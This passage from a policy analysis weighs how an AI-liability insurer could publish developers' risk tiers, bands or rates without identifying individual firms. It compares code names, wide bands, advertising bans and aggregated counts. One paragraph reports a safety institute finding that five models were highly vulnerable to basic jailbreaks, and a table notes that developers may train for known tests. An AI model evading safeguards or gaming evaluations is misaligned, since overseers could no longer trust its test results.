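| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% |

The sixth developer is now identified, although neither it nor the insurer has said anything. The other five would not even have to publish their rates, because each could simply promise in its sales contracts that it is not in the top tier.

Timing can identify a developer too. If the number of developers in the top tier rises from zero to one in a quarter when only one developer trained a major new model, most people will guess which developer it was. They might also guess wrong, and the insurer could not correct them without breaking its secrecy rules.

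### Code names for AI models

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five publicly available models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The code names gave developers little protection from that finding, because it applied to every model in the group. They were more useful for hiding differences between the models, such as which ones could complete simple tasks on their own.

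The institute had begun naming models by November 2024, starting with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had tested with its US counterpart. It also named Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra in its 2026 reports on them. The institute does not appear to have published a reason for the change. One practical explanation is that a code name is of little use in a detailed report on a single new model.

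Publishing named results does not seem to have ended developers' cooperation. In 2026 the institute was still testing leading models with their safeguards off, which is modest evidence against the fear that developers would stop being candid. But the institute's reports don't directly raise a developer's costs, as a premium would, so developers might be more guarded with an insurer.

### Advertising bans, wider bands and larger groups

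The insurer could try to protect the sixth developer by forbidding the other five to reveal their tiers. The ban would have to cover advertisements and private answers to customers and other insurers. It would also remove much of the reward for being safe. In the earlier example, better safeguards paid for themselves only if the rate was public, so under a ban the developer would lose $100 million a year by improving them.

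Wider bands would hide each developer among more of its rivals. The six developers' risk-based premiums were $40 million, $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $140 million and $180 million. The insurer could put them in three bands of two, charging $50 million, $90 million and $160 million, or in two bands of three, charging $60 million and $140 million. The table shows what F, the riskiest, would save each year by reducing its risk to the level of a safer rival, if the band rates stayed the same.

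| F becomes as safe as | Individual rates | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| D | $80 million | $70 million | $0 |
| C | $100 million | $70 million | $80 million |

With two bands, F saves nothing until it improves a great deal. Korea has instead added grades. It had three in fiscal 2019, as Ki describes in *Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation Revises Deposit Insurance Premium Rates*, and now has seven. Because Korea has hundreds of firms, it can use narrower tiers and still publish the number in each without identifying many of them.

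An AI insurer could avoid most of this cost by charging individual rates in private and publishing only the wide bands. F would then save $40 million by becoming as safe as E, even though its public band would stay the same. If the insurer named the developers in each band, customers would know that F was among the riskier three but not that it was the worst. A developer close to a boundary would still have a lot to gain by lobbying for the better band.

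Adding smaller companies to the published counts would also help. If the scheme covered 60 small AI companies as well as the six large developers, and five of the 66 were in the top tier, the count would not show whether any of the five was a large developer. The insurer would have to withhold the tier's total premiums, though. If small companies paid about $500,000 each and the five together paid $182 million, at least one of them would have to be large. And if the tiers depended heavily on a model's capability, people would assume that the large developers were at the top anyway. If the count did hide the large developers, it would put no public pressure on them to improve.

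### Comparing the options

In this table, a run means a sudden loss of customers or funding. The entries are judgments based mostly on experience with banks. Unless otherwise noted, they are for a case with about six developers.

| What the insurer publishes | Runs | Stigma | Candor | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low, unless a rate leaks | Low | Least reason to hide problems | Favors and punishments are hard to detect |
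| Formula only | Low | Low | Little effect, but developers may train for known tests | Officials have to explain their method, but outsiders can't check the results |
| Tier counts for six developers | Moderate | High for the last one not cleared | Similar to naming the tiers, if identification is likely | Critics may target the wrong company |
| Tier counts for hundreds of firms | Low | Low | Little effect | General leniency shows, but favors to one firm don't |
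| Results under code names | Moderate, if readers can match the names | Moderate | Some reason to hide problems | Developers with similar results but different rates stand out |
| Named rates after two years | Low | Moderate, if rates rarely change | Some caution about the future record | Abuse comes to light late |
| Named requirements without grades | Moderate, but lower if the requirement fixes the problem | Moderate | Some reason to hide problems | Developers and rivals can challenge unequal treatment |
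| Named wide bands | Moderate | High in the worst band | Strong reason to hide problems near a boundary | Lobbying concentrates on the boundaries |
| Every developer's rate | Highest | Highest | Strongest reason to hide problems | Favors are easiest to detect, and punishment is most powerful |

An insurer could combine several of these, but two publications that are harmless separately can together identify a developer. If the formula and most of the inputs are public, outsiders can calculate most of each developer's score. They might find that only one of the six could have reached the top tier. If the insurer also published a count showing one developer in that tier, they would know which one it was. Before each release, the insurer would have to check what a well-informed rival could work out by combining it with everything already published.
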